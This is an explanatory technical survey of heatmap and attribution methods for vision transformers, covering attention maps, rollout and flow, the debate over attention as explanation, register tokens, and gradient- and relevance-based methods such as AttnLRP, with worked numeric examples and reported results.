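The most common type of attention map shows the CLS token's attention to each patch in the last layer. Attention maps need no backward pass or choice of class, unlike gradient maps and nearly all CAM methods.

A layer with 12 heads gives 12 such maps, which people either show separately or average into one. If one head gives a patch a weight of 0.6 and the other eleven give it 0, the patch gets 0.05 in the average. Some transformers, such as Swin and PVT, have no CLS token. For these two, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the attention that each patch receives from all the others.

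### What the last layer's map omits

In one head, let $a_j$ be the weight that the CLS token gives to token $j$, and let $v_j$ be token $j$'s value vector, which is the content it passes on. The head's output for the CLS token is

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The map shows only the weights $a_j$. It leaves out several things that affect the prediction:

- The value vectors can differ in length. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 adds a vector of length 0.5.
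- The skip connection carries over what the CLS token already held. If earlier layers have settled the class, the last layer's attention may add almost nothing.
- The feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each token separately, can strengthen, cancel or transform what attention brought in.
- Earlier layers have already mixed information from different patches.
- The class being explained plays no part in the weights.

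An image's attention map is the same for every class, because the network computes all the attention weights before it applies any class weights. If $z$ is the final state of the CLS token, the score of class $c$ is $S_c = w_c^T z + b_c$, where $w_c$ holds the class weights. Reversing the sign of the weights for "cat" turns all the evidence for a cat into evidence against one, but leaves the map unchanged.

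### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for tracing attention back to the input. Both account for skip connections and for how earlier layers mix information between tokens.

Let $V_l$ be a matrix with one row for each token's vector at layer $l$, and let $W_l$ be the layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads. If attention simply mixed the token vectors, a layer with a skip connection would compute

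$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W_l V_l = (I + W_l)\,V_l$$

Each row of $I + W_l$ sums to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it. Rollout then multiplies the resulting matrices across all $L$ layers:

$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1, \qquad A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

The CLS token's row of $R$ gives the heatmap. Each entry is the sum of the weights of all paths from the CLS token in the last layer to one input token, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

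#### A two-layer example

Take a network with a CLS token and two patches, P1 and P2. In layer 1, P1 attends wholly to P2 and the other tokens attend to themselves. In layer 2, the CLS token attends wholly to P1 and the others attend to themselves. With rows and columns in the order CLS, P1, P2, the matrices are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

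The CLS row of $A_2 A_1$ is half the first row of $A_1$ plus half the second, which gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

| Method | CLS | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Product of attention matrices without the identity | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention rollout | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention flow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Last-layer attention puts all the weight on P1, although the token at P1 already contains content from P2. Multiplying the attention matrices without adding the identity matrix puts all the weight on P2, because it leaves out the content that the skip connection carried forward at P1. Rollout divides the weight equally between the two patches.

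Attention flow treats the weights as capacities and computes the largest flow that can pass from the CLS token to each input token. The largest flow along a single path equals the smallest weight on it. The path to P2 has two edges of 0.5, so its flow is 0.5, whereas rollout multiplies them to get 0.25. The flows sum to 1.5 because the method computes each one separately, and the flows to P1 and P2 use the same first edge.

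Flow is also much slower. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, its running time grows as $d^2 n^4$, compared with $d n^2$ for rollout. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, the first figure is about 470,000 times the second, which is probably why rollout is more common for images.

#### The assumption of linear mixing

Rollout assumes that each layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the token vectors. Layers also transform the vectors with learned value and output matrices, rescale them, and apply a nonlinear feed-forward network.

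Setting both weights to one half also assumes that attention and the skip connection contribute equally, and this assumption produces the tie between P1 and P2 in the example. If the skip connection contributed ten times as much as attention, the CLS row would be about (0.909, 0.083, 0.008), and P1 would be ten times as bright as P2.

Rollout and flow do not use the class weights $w_c$, so they also give the same map for every class. Other methods make the map depend on the class by weighting attention with gradients or by propagating relevance (see the next section).

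#### How well the maps predict the effect of removing words

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on their six-layer text model, which predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the correct answer depends on "key". They replaced one word at a time with an unknown-word token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

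Over 2,000 sentences, this change had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with last-layer attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. With input gradients as the measure of importance, the correlations were closer together, at 0.46 for last-layer attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

The advantage of rollout and flow over last-layer attention almost disappeared in DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, on 100 sentences from a sentiment task. Correlations with input gradients were only 0.09 for last-layer attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout is a better summary of where information could have come from, but it doesn't reliably rank the inputs by their effect on the output.

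### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention maps concerns language models with a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models in which a recurrent network, a BiLSTM, reads a text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. The attention layer averages these vectors with weights $\alpha_t$, and the prediction is

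$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights of the output layer and $\sigma$ turns the result into probabilities.

#### Jain and Wallace's two tests

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with the change in output from leaving out each word in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

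For negative film reviews, attention weights had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of leaving words out. For newsgroup posts about baseball, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.05. On most datasets, the two comparison measures correlated considerably more strongly with each other than with attention.

In a simpler model, which processed each word separately before averaging, attention weights had correlations of about 0.65 with gradients on both datasets. The results probably differ because the BiLSTM's vector for a word also holds information about its neighbours, so a weight on that vector does not apply to the word alone.

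The second test was whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model gave the review a positive score of 0.01 either way. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

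Different attention weights can produce the same score. Suppose a model reads three words, and its score would be 3, 3 or 0 if all the attention were on the first, second or third word. Weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give a score of 2.7, but a heatmap would highlight the first word in one case and the second in the other.

The exceptions included hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, where moving the attention usually did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes strongly indicate the diagnosis, so other words can't replace them.

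#### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for every text without showing that any trained model would produce the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one of several explanations, so finding another doesn't make it false.

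They proposed four tests of their own:

1. They fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the model. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell by less than 0.01. They dropped these datasets, since attention can hardly explain predictions that don't need it. For diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
2. They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights stayed similar for film-review sentences but varied widely for hospital notes without diabetes. For those notes, finding very different weights is less surprising.
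3. They gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too.
4. They trained a whole second model to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible.

The fourth test produced convincing adversarial models. On film reviews, the second model matched the original's F1 score, and its output probabilities differed by only 0.014 on average. Its attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter still found that keeping the same predictions limited how much the attention could differ, and more so than the text-by-text search had suggested.

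The third test separated the original weights from most of the adversarial ones. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores with different attention weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
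| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This result does not show that the original model based a particular prediction on the highlighted words.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found models whose predictions could be produced with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can still give a plausible account of a decision, but warn against treating it as the "one true, faithful interpretation".

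### What carries over to vision transformers

Neither paper tested images or transformers. The comparison with other importance measures applies most directly to vision transformers, because covering a patch of an image is like leaving out a word. The explanation for the low correlations also applies, probably more strongly, because a vision transformer mixes information between patches in every layer.

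Different attention weights can also produce the same prediction in vision transformers, at least in the last layer. In the base vision transformer, each head computes a 64-number output for the CLS token from 197 weights that must sum to one. Keeping the output and the sum fixed imposes at most 65 constraints, so the weights can change in at least 132 independent directions without affecting the prediction. How far they can change before one of them reaches zero depends on the image.

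Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection also applies. Nobody has shown that a trained network would produce those alternative weights, and changing attention in an earlier layer changes the input to every later layer. Their test with equal weights would be easy to repeat on a vision transformer and would show whether the last layer's attention matters for the task.

Later work has mostly moved towards a middle position. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) cite a mathematical analysis by Lopardo and colleagues (2024), who found that attention and methods such as gradients give related but distinct explanations. They also cite a review by Bibal and colleagues (2022), who agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that attention can be one explanation among several.

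### Object outlines from models without classes

Some of the clearest attention maps come from DINO, a method that trains vision transformers without labels. A student network and a teacher network receive differently altered versions of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) note in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that attention in the last layer of DINO models often covers coherent parts of the image. Algorithms such as LOST use these models to find objects without human annotations.

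DINO has no classes, so the outlines in its attention maps don't explain a classification, although they look as if they do. Suppose a DINO model is frozen and two classifiers are trained on its CLS token, one for dog breeds and one for indoor and outdoor scenes. Both classifiers share the same attention map for any given image. If the map outlines a dog, the CLS token has drawn heavily on the tokens there, but the scene classifier may ignore all the information that came from them.

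### Why some maps light up empty background

DINOv2, the successor to DINO, performs better on many tasks, but its attention maps contain isolated bright patches in places such as plain sky or a blank wall. Darcet and colleagues found similar patches in OpenCLIP, which learns from images with captions, and in DeiT-III, which learns from class labels, but not in DINO.

#### High-norm tokens

Darcet and colleagues traced the bright patches to tokens whose output vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. Such tokens made up 2.37% of the total in the largest DINOv2 model. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They tended to occur where a patch closely resembled its neighbours and so added little new information.

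Darcet and colleagues tested what information high-norm tokens contain by training simple linear models on single tokens. The models identified a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time from normal tokens and 22.8% from high-norm ones. High-norm tokens were better for classifying the whole image. On photographs of aircraft, a single high-norm token gave an accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 17.1% for a normal token and 87.3% for the CLS token.

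In their interpretation, the network reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. If so, the map correctly shows that the CLS token draws on the token at that position. The error is in drawing the weight over the patch of sky where the token started, because the token no longer represents the sky.

#### Registers

Darcet and colleagues gave the network extra tokens for this purpose, called registers. These tokens have learned starting values and correspond to no part of the image, and the network discards them at the end. Training with one register was enough to remove the visible bright patches from DINOv2's maps, although most of their experiments used four. The ImageNet accuracy of their DINOv2 model rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and the share of images in which LOST correctly located an object rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset. *Vision Transformers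 Need Registers* has since influenced standard designs. The updated vision transformer in *ViT-5* (2026) includes four registers by default, and the paper attributes the model's clearer attention maps to them and to a different encoding of position.

Registers can also be added without training. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in one feed-forward layer of an OpenCLIP model had consistently high activations at the high-norm tokens. They could move the bright patches anywhere in the image, even into the shape of a heart, by changing where such neurons were active. They then added one blank token and moved the high activations there, which cleaned up the attention map.

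The intervention comes close to an alternative-attention test for images. It changed DINOv2's attention map considerably but left its ImageNet accuracy at 86.3%. Individual predictions may have changed, though, and the network could still read the stored information from the new token. When Jiang and colleagues switched the neurons off in OpenCLIP instead of moving their activity, accuracy fell by about 20%, so the network needed the stored information, though not at a particular place in the image.

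Jiang and colleagues also showed that a high-norm token loses the content of its own patch. CLIP models can misclassify an object if someone writes another object's name on it. Such writing caused misclassification in 50.5% of cases on one dataset, but in only 7.5% after the researchers moved the high activations onto the patches with the writing. The pixels of a bright background patch of this kind may therefore hardly influence the prediction.

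Cleaner maps don't always fit the objects better. Jiang and colleagues used the average last-layer attention to separate objects from background. Adding the token raised the overlap with the true outlines from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP, but only from 38.3% to 38.9% for DINOv2. The DINOv2 version trained with registers scored lower, at 33.9%.

#### Bright patches that registers don't explain

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated much of this work and confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps. But in the second-largest DINOv2 model, they found that some bright patches had tokens with ordinary norms. A bright patch in the background therefore doesn't prove that its token has a high norm, and checking requires measuring the length of the token's vector as well as its attention weight. They also found high-norm tokens in several small models, so model size alone doesn't determine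 whether these tokens appear, and it remains unclear why they do.

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that high norms are a symptom of a broader tendency to store information about objects in background tokens. They measured how similar each patch's final vector was to the CLS token's. In a supervised vision transformer, the most similar patch lay inside the object's box in 42.7% of images, and with registers the figure was almost the same, at 41.5%. For ResNet, a convolutional network, it was 68.4%.

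They then removed patches from the input image. Removing the half whose tokens were most similar to the CLS token, the network's summary of the image, did not reduce accuracy, but removing the least similar patches reduced it sharply.

When Shi and colleagues restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model, the most similar patch fell inside the object's box in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%. This supports their view that unrestricted attention lets information about the object spread into the background. The restriction also reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

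These results concern similarity between vectors, not attention. The two can differ widely, as in DINO, whose attention maps are clean but whose most similar patch was on the object in only 45.3% of images.

### Recent work on rollout

#### Filtering the attention of each head

Ayyar and colleagues tried to improve rollout by removing weak attention values. Their method, RFEM, works in three steps:

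1. It computes a separate rollout for each head number, without averaging the heads in each layer first.
2. It calculates the mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the values for head $h$. Values of at least $\mu_h + K\sigma_h$ become 1 and all others become 0, where $K$ is a setting chosen by the user.
3. It adds up the filtered maps, weighting each one by the largest value that head had before filtering.

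For example, if nine values are 0.05 and one is 0.55, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.15. With $K = 1$ the threshold is 0.25, so only the largest value remains. The filter removes faint background, but it also removes the differences among the values that pass.

RFEM's first step connects each head in one layer with the head of the same number in the next, but the numbering is arbitrary. Reordering the heads in one layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the RFEM map. Ordinary rollout averages over the heads, so their order doesn't affect its map.

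Ayyar and colleagues compared the maps with records of human attention. On 1,000 photographs from the SALICON dataset, which uses mouse movements as a substitute for gaze, the correlation rose from 0.550 with rollout to 0.603 with RFEM. The deletion score, where lower is better, barely changed, from 0.324 to 0.323. It improved more on photographs of Mexican buildings, from 0.345 to 0.323.

The filter therefore made the maps more similar to human attention on SALICON, but this doesn't show that they better matched what the network used. Like rollout, the basic method still ignores the value vectors and gives one map for all classes. Ayyar and colleagues also offer a second version that weights attention by class gradients.

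#### Rollout as a propagation operator

In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) examined how the rollout matrix changes as a network gets deeper. They treat the matrix as a description of how attention spreads information between tokens, and say they don't claim that it explains the prediction.

Each row of the matrix shows where one token's information came from, according to rollout. To measure how much the rows differ, Biccari and colleagues use the Dobrushin coefficient:

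$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if at least two rows have no overlap. In the two-layer example, the rows that differ the most are those for CLS, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and P2, (0, 0, 1), which give a coefficient of 0.75.

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to predict people's age from 72 health measurements, using one token per measurement. They averaged the rollout matrices over the test data. The coefficient was 0.17 with three layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. In the deeper networks, rollout produced almost the same result for every token.

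Much of this decline may come from rollout's formula. If all tokens in a layer had the same attention weights, only the identity term would make their rows differ, and the coefficient would halve with each layer. After 11 layers it would be about 0.0005, close to the measured value.

The shared row was not uniform, and it differed between trained and untrained networks, so training affected it. Its connection to the predictions was weaker. Rollout's six highest-ranked measurements overlapped substantially with the top six from a gradient-based attribution method, but the full rankings were almost uncorrelated.

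The study did not include images, and its networks had no CLS token. If a vision transformer behaves the same way, the CLS token's rollout map will look almost identical to the map for a patch in the corner of the image. Drawing both maps to check this takes little extra computation, because the rollout matrix already contains a row for every token.

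## Class-specific heatmaps for transformers and for models that answer in text

Attention weights alone give the same map for every class, but gradients can turn them into a map for one class. Suppose the CLS token gives each of two patches an attention weight of 0.5. We multiply each weight by the gradient of a class score with respect to that weight, then replace negative results with zero:

| Class | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × attention | Positive part |
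|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, −1) | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1, 2) | (−0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The same attention row now gives one map for "cat" and another for "dog".

The gradient also brings in much of what the raw weights leave out. If a head's output for the CLS token is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, then

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial o} \cdot v_j$$

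This depends on the value vector $v_j$ and on how the later layers use the head's output for class $c$. A patch with a large attention weight but a very short value vector therefore gets a small product. The product is only a first-order estimate, and it treats the weights as independent, although softmax forces them to sum to one.

### Combining gradients with relevance

The best-known early method of this kind, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), combines gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with an amount of relevance at the chosen class and passes it back through the network, dividing the relevance of each layer's outputs among that layer's inputs. Under the conservation rule, the total stays the same from layer to layer.

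#### Layers with negative values

LRP rules for convolutional networks usually assume ReLUs, whose outputs are never negative. Vision transformers use GELU, which can produce negative values. Chefer and colleagues therefore divide relevance according to the positive products of input and weight:

$$p_{ij} = (x_j w_{ji})^+, \qquad R_j = \sum_i \frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_k p_{ik}}\, R_i$$

Here $x_j$ is an input, $w_{ji}$ is its weight for output $i$, and $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The rule divides output $i$'s relevance among the inputs in proportion to $p_{ij}$. For example, inputs of (2, −1, 1) with weights of (1.5, −1, −2) give products of 3, 1 and −2, so the inputs receive 75%, 25% and 0% of the relevance. The older rule counts only positive inputs with positive weights, so it would give all the relevance to the first input.

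#### Skip connections and matrix products

A skip connection adds two vectors, and dividing relevance in proportion to the two terms can produce very large values. For example, if the terms are 100 and −99, their sum is 1, so a relevance of 1 is split into 100 and −99. The total is still correct, but the individual values can become extremely large over many layers.

Attention causes a different problem because it multiplies two matrices, the attention weights and the value vectors, and both depend on the image. The propagation rule gives the full relevance to each matrix, which doubles the total.

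Chefer and colleagues correct both problems with one normalisation. Let $\Sigma$ be the relevance that arrives at the operation, and let $\Sigma_u$ and $\Sigma_v$ be the totals that the rule gives to the two inputs $u$ and $v$. The corrected relevance for $u$ is

$$\bar{R}^u = R^u \cdot \frac{|\Sigma_u|}{|\Sigma_u| + |\Sigma_v|} \cdot \frac{\Sigma}{\Sigma_u}$$

and the formula for $v$ is the same with the letters exchanged. In the skip connection example, the terms now receive 0.503 and 0.497. In the matrix product, each factor receives half. The totals add up to $\Sigma$ and neither can be negative. However, the term of −99 pulled the sum down and still ends up with positive relevance, so the correction gains stability by giving up information about the sign.

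#### From blocks to a heatmap

The remaining steps resemble attention rollout:

1. For each transformer block $b$, multiply the relevance of every attention weight by its gradient.
2. Replace negative products with zero and average over the heads.
3. Add the identity matrix to account for the skip connection.
4. Multiply the resulting matrices across all $B$ blocks.
5. Take the CLS token's row, drop the entry for the CLS token itself, and arrange the rest as a grid.

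In symbols, with $\nabla A_b$ for the gradients, $R_b$ for the relevance and $\mathbb{E}_h$ for the average over heads,

$$\bar{A}_b = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_b \odot R_b)^+\big], \qquad C = \bar{A}_B \cdots \bar{A}_1$$

Suppose the last block has a weighted entry of 0.4 from the CLS token to patch P1, the block before it has an entry of 0.5 from P1 to patch P2, and all other weighted entries are zero. The CLS row of $C$ is then 1 for the CLS token, 0.4 for P1 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for P2.

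The method keeps total relevance constant during propagation, but multiplying by gradients, dropping negative values and multiplying across blocks all change the total. The finished map therefore does not divide the class score among the patches.

#### Results in 2020

Chefer and colleagues tested the base vision transformer on ImageNet. They compared the maps with object outlines in 4,276 images, and also masked pixels in the 50,000 validation images. The table gives the overlap with the outlines (mean intersection over union) and the area under the accuracy curve when they masked the most or least relevant pixels first. All values are percentages.

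| Method | Overlap (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the last attention layer | 40.82 | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Last-layer attention | 46.37 | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 55.42 | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| LRP stopped at the last attention layer | 57.94 | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Gradients with relevance | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |

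The new method scored best on every measure, but it beat rollout by only about one point when the least relevant pixels were removed first. Using the last block alone gave an overlap of 59.93, about two points lower than taking the product over blocks. Replacing the gradients with the attention weights gave an overlap of 59.88.

The maps also depended on the chosen class. Computing them for the correct class instead of the predicted one lowered the score for masking the most relevant pixels from 17.03 to 16.04. For LRP stopped at the last attention layer, the score was 19.64 either way. The two classes differ only when the network is wrong, so this test can show class-specific behaviour only on images the network misclassifies. The paper's photographs with two objects are more direct evidence, since the new method gave a separate map for each object, but there are only a handful of them.

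### Leaving out relevance

A year later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance with the attention weights themselves:

$$\bar{A}_b = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_b \odot A_b)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_b R$$

The matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and the update runs from the first block to the last, repeating the calculation from the cat-and-dog example in each block.

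On the same masking tests, the simpler version scored 17.32 with the most relevant pixels masked first and 54.61 with the least relevant masked first. These scores are almost the same as the earlier ones, so the elaborate relevance rules had contributed little. The simpler version needs only the attention weights and their gradients, whereas LRP needs a special implementation of every layer.

It also works for models in which one set of tokens attends to another. The object detector DETR has a vector called a query for each object it might find, and the queries attend to the image. The row of the relevance matrix for one query gives a heatmap for one detected object. When Chefer and colleagues used these heatmaps as outlines on the COCO dataset, average precision was 13.1%, compared with 7.2% for their 2020 method and 0.1% for rollout. Even 13.1% indicates rough outlines, because they counted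 an overlap of 0.2 as a match instead of the usual 0.5 and left out small objects.

LXMERT, which answers questions about images, lost little accuracy even after more than 80% of the image tokens were removed, starting with the least relevant. However, the question stayed intact, and the model can answer some questions without the image.

### AttnLRP

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) returned to relevance propagation and derived separate rules for the operations that standard LRP handles badly. Their main objections to gradient-weighted attention were that it shows only positive evidence and that it builds the map from attention weights alone, which limits the resolution and leaves checkerboard patterns. Their method carries relevance through every layer to the pixels.

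#### The rules

For a linear layer, relevance goes to each input in proportion to the input times its weight, including when that product is negative. GELU has one input for each output, so the relevance passes through unchanged.

When attention weights are multiplied by values, each factor receives half of the product's relevance. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.5 and single-number values of 3 and 1. The output is 2, with 1.5 from the first token and 0.5 from the second. If the output has a relevance of 2, the attention weights receive 0.75 and 0.25, and so do the values.

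LayerNorm rescales each token's vector to a standard size by dividing it, so doubling the input hardly changes the output. Multiplying gradient by input therefore gives products that sum to close to zero, and nearly all the relevance would disappear. AttnLRP uses a special rule that treats the divisor as a constant, so the relevance passes through the layer.

For softmax, AttnLRP uses a first-order approximation. If $x_i$ is an input, $s_i$ the matching output and $R_i$ that output's relevance, the input receives

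$$x_i\Big(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Big)$$

With inputs of 2 and 0, the softmax outputs are 0.881 and 0.119. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has a relevance of 0, the inputs receive 0.238 and 0. The other 0.762 goes to a constant term that is not part of either input. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that softmax gives nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the output is not due to the inputs.

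An earlier method, conservative propagation (CP-LRP), avoids this step. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the main causes of unreliable relevance. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values, which would receive 1.5 and 0.5 in the example above. The result shows what the tokens passed on, but not why the network attended to them.

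#### How much the rules help

Achtibat and colleagues removed patches from ImageNet photographs in order of relevance. Their score is the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant patches first and one for removing the most relevant first, so higher is better.

| Method on ViT-B-16 | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention map | 0.27 |
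| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| CP-LRP, standard rule for linear layers | 2.53 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (the 2021 version) | 2.60 |
| KernelSHAP, from many masked images | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule for linear layers | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule for linear layers | 6.19 |

Most of the improvement comes from the γ-rule, an older LRP technique that enlarges positive weights. If two positive inputs contribute 3 and −2 to an output of 1, the standard rule multiplies the output's relevance by 3 for the first input and by −2 for the second. With γ = 0.25, the contribution of 3 counts as 3.75, and the factors shrink to 2.14 and −1.14. Over many layers, the smaller factors prevent large values of opposite sign from building up and appearing as noise. Changing the rule for linear layers raised CP-LRP's score by 3.53, while the new rules for attention added only 0.13. The best value of γ has to be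 found by trial, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

#### Keeping the total constant

The LRP methods are meant to conserve relevance, but they lose some of it. *Revisiting LRP* points out that they ignore positional encoding, the information about location that a transformer adds to its tokens, so they lose the relevance that belongs to a patch's position.

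*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the class score remained in the map. AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 29% and CP-LRP's rule kept 82%. On the base vision transformer, the softmax rule located objects better but more than doubled the conservation error. Achtibat and colleagues would attribute the missing relevance to the constant terms rather than call it an error. Even so, a map that holds 29% of the score can be used to rank the patches but doesn't show how the full score is divided among them.

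Many current transformers are even harder to explain, because they restrict attention to small windows or merge neighbouring tokens between stages. AttnLRP has no rules for some of these steps. When Nishankar and colleagues extended it by using ordinary gradients where rules were missing, the total relevance fell to zero deep inside some networks and grew several times too large in others. The maps still located objects well, because a map's highest value can fall on the object even when the total is wrong.

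The method, HiLRP, sorts a model's operations into four kinds: linear maps, products of two activation-dependent quantities, normalisations, and rearrangements of tokens. Each kind has one rule, so a new architecture needs a new rule only if it contains a new kind of operation. For example, Swin merges four neighbouring tokens with a linear map. If their positive contributions to a merged value are 4, 3, 2 and 1, they receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its relevance. The software stops with an error if a normalisation layer runs without its rule, because a single missed layer can silently reduce the relevance to zero.

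#### Evidence against a class

Gradient-weighted attention discards negative products, so it can't distinguish a patch that counts against the class from one that has no effect. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) introduces BiCAM, which shows evidence both for and against the class. The paper's test removes all 196 patches one at a time and scores the gap between the two removal orders, as in the AttnLRP test but on a different scale.

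| Method | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| LRP | 0.340 | 0.403 |
| AGCAM, another gradient and attention method | 0.369 | 0.427 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 |

On ImageNet, BiCAM was slightly worse than AGCAM at finding the most important patches (0.165 against 0.161, where lower is better). Its lead came from the test that removes the least important patches first. This makes sense if the patches it ranks lowest count against the class, because removing them should help the prediction. Rollout did much worse on the two-class data, probably because it uses the same map for both classes.

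#### Changing the network

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, redesigned the transformer to make the contributions available directly. In their network, HiT, patch tokens never attend to one another. Each patch goes through its own feed-forward layers, and the CLS token only collects weighted sums from the patches. Its final state is therefore a sum over patches and layers:

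$$z = \sum_{l}\sum_{j} u_{lj}, \qquad S_c = \sum_{l}\sum_{j} w_c^T u_{lj}$$

Here $u_{lj}$ is what patch $j$ adds in layer $l$, including an equal share of the constant terms. Applying the class weights to each patch's total gives a map whose values sum to the class score, as in CAM for convolutional networks. Jeanneret and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as reasonable.

The sum is exact, but the patches are not independent. Softmax divides attention among all of them, so removing one patch changes the weights of the others, and the score doesn't simply fall by the removed patch's share. HiT also has to be trained from scratch, so it can't explain an existing vision transformer.

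### Moving Grad-CAM to patch tokens

Grad-CAM needs feature maps, and a transformer has none in the usual sense. Eshghi and colleagues report that later methods instead use patch tokens, class tokens, prompt tokens and attention matrices. Methods that use patch tokens treat each of the 768 numbers in a token's vector as a channel. The values of one channel across all patches form a 14 × 14 grid, and Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient.

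The choice of layer matters more in a transformer than in a convolutional network. The classifier uses only the CLS token from the last block's output, so the gradient at every patch token there is zero and the map is blank. Users have to take the tokens from before the last attention layer. Chefer and colleagues instead used the CLS token's attention to the patches as the feature maps, with one map per head.

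Averaging the gradient over the patches can also remove the differences that make a map useful. In the cat-and-dog example, the gradients (2, −1) and (−1, 2) both average 0.5, so Grad-CAM multiplies the attention row by 0.5 for both classes and gives each the same map, (0.25, 0.25).

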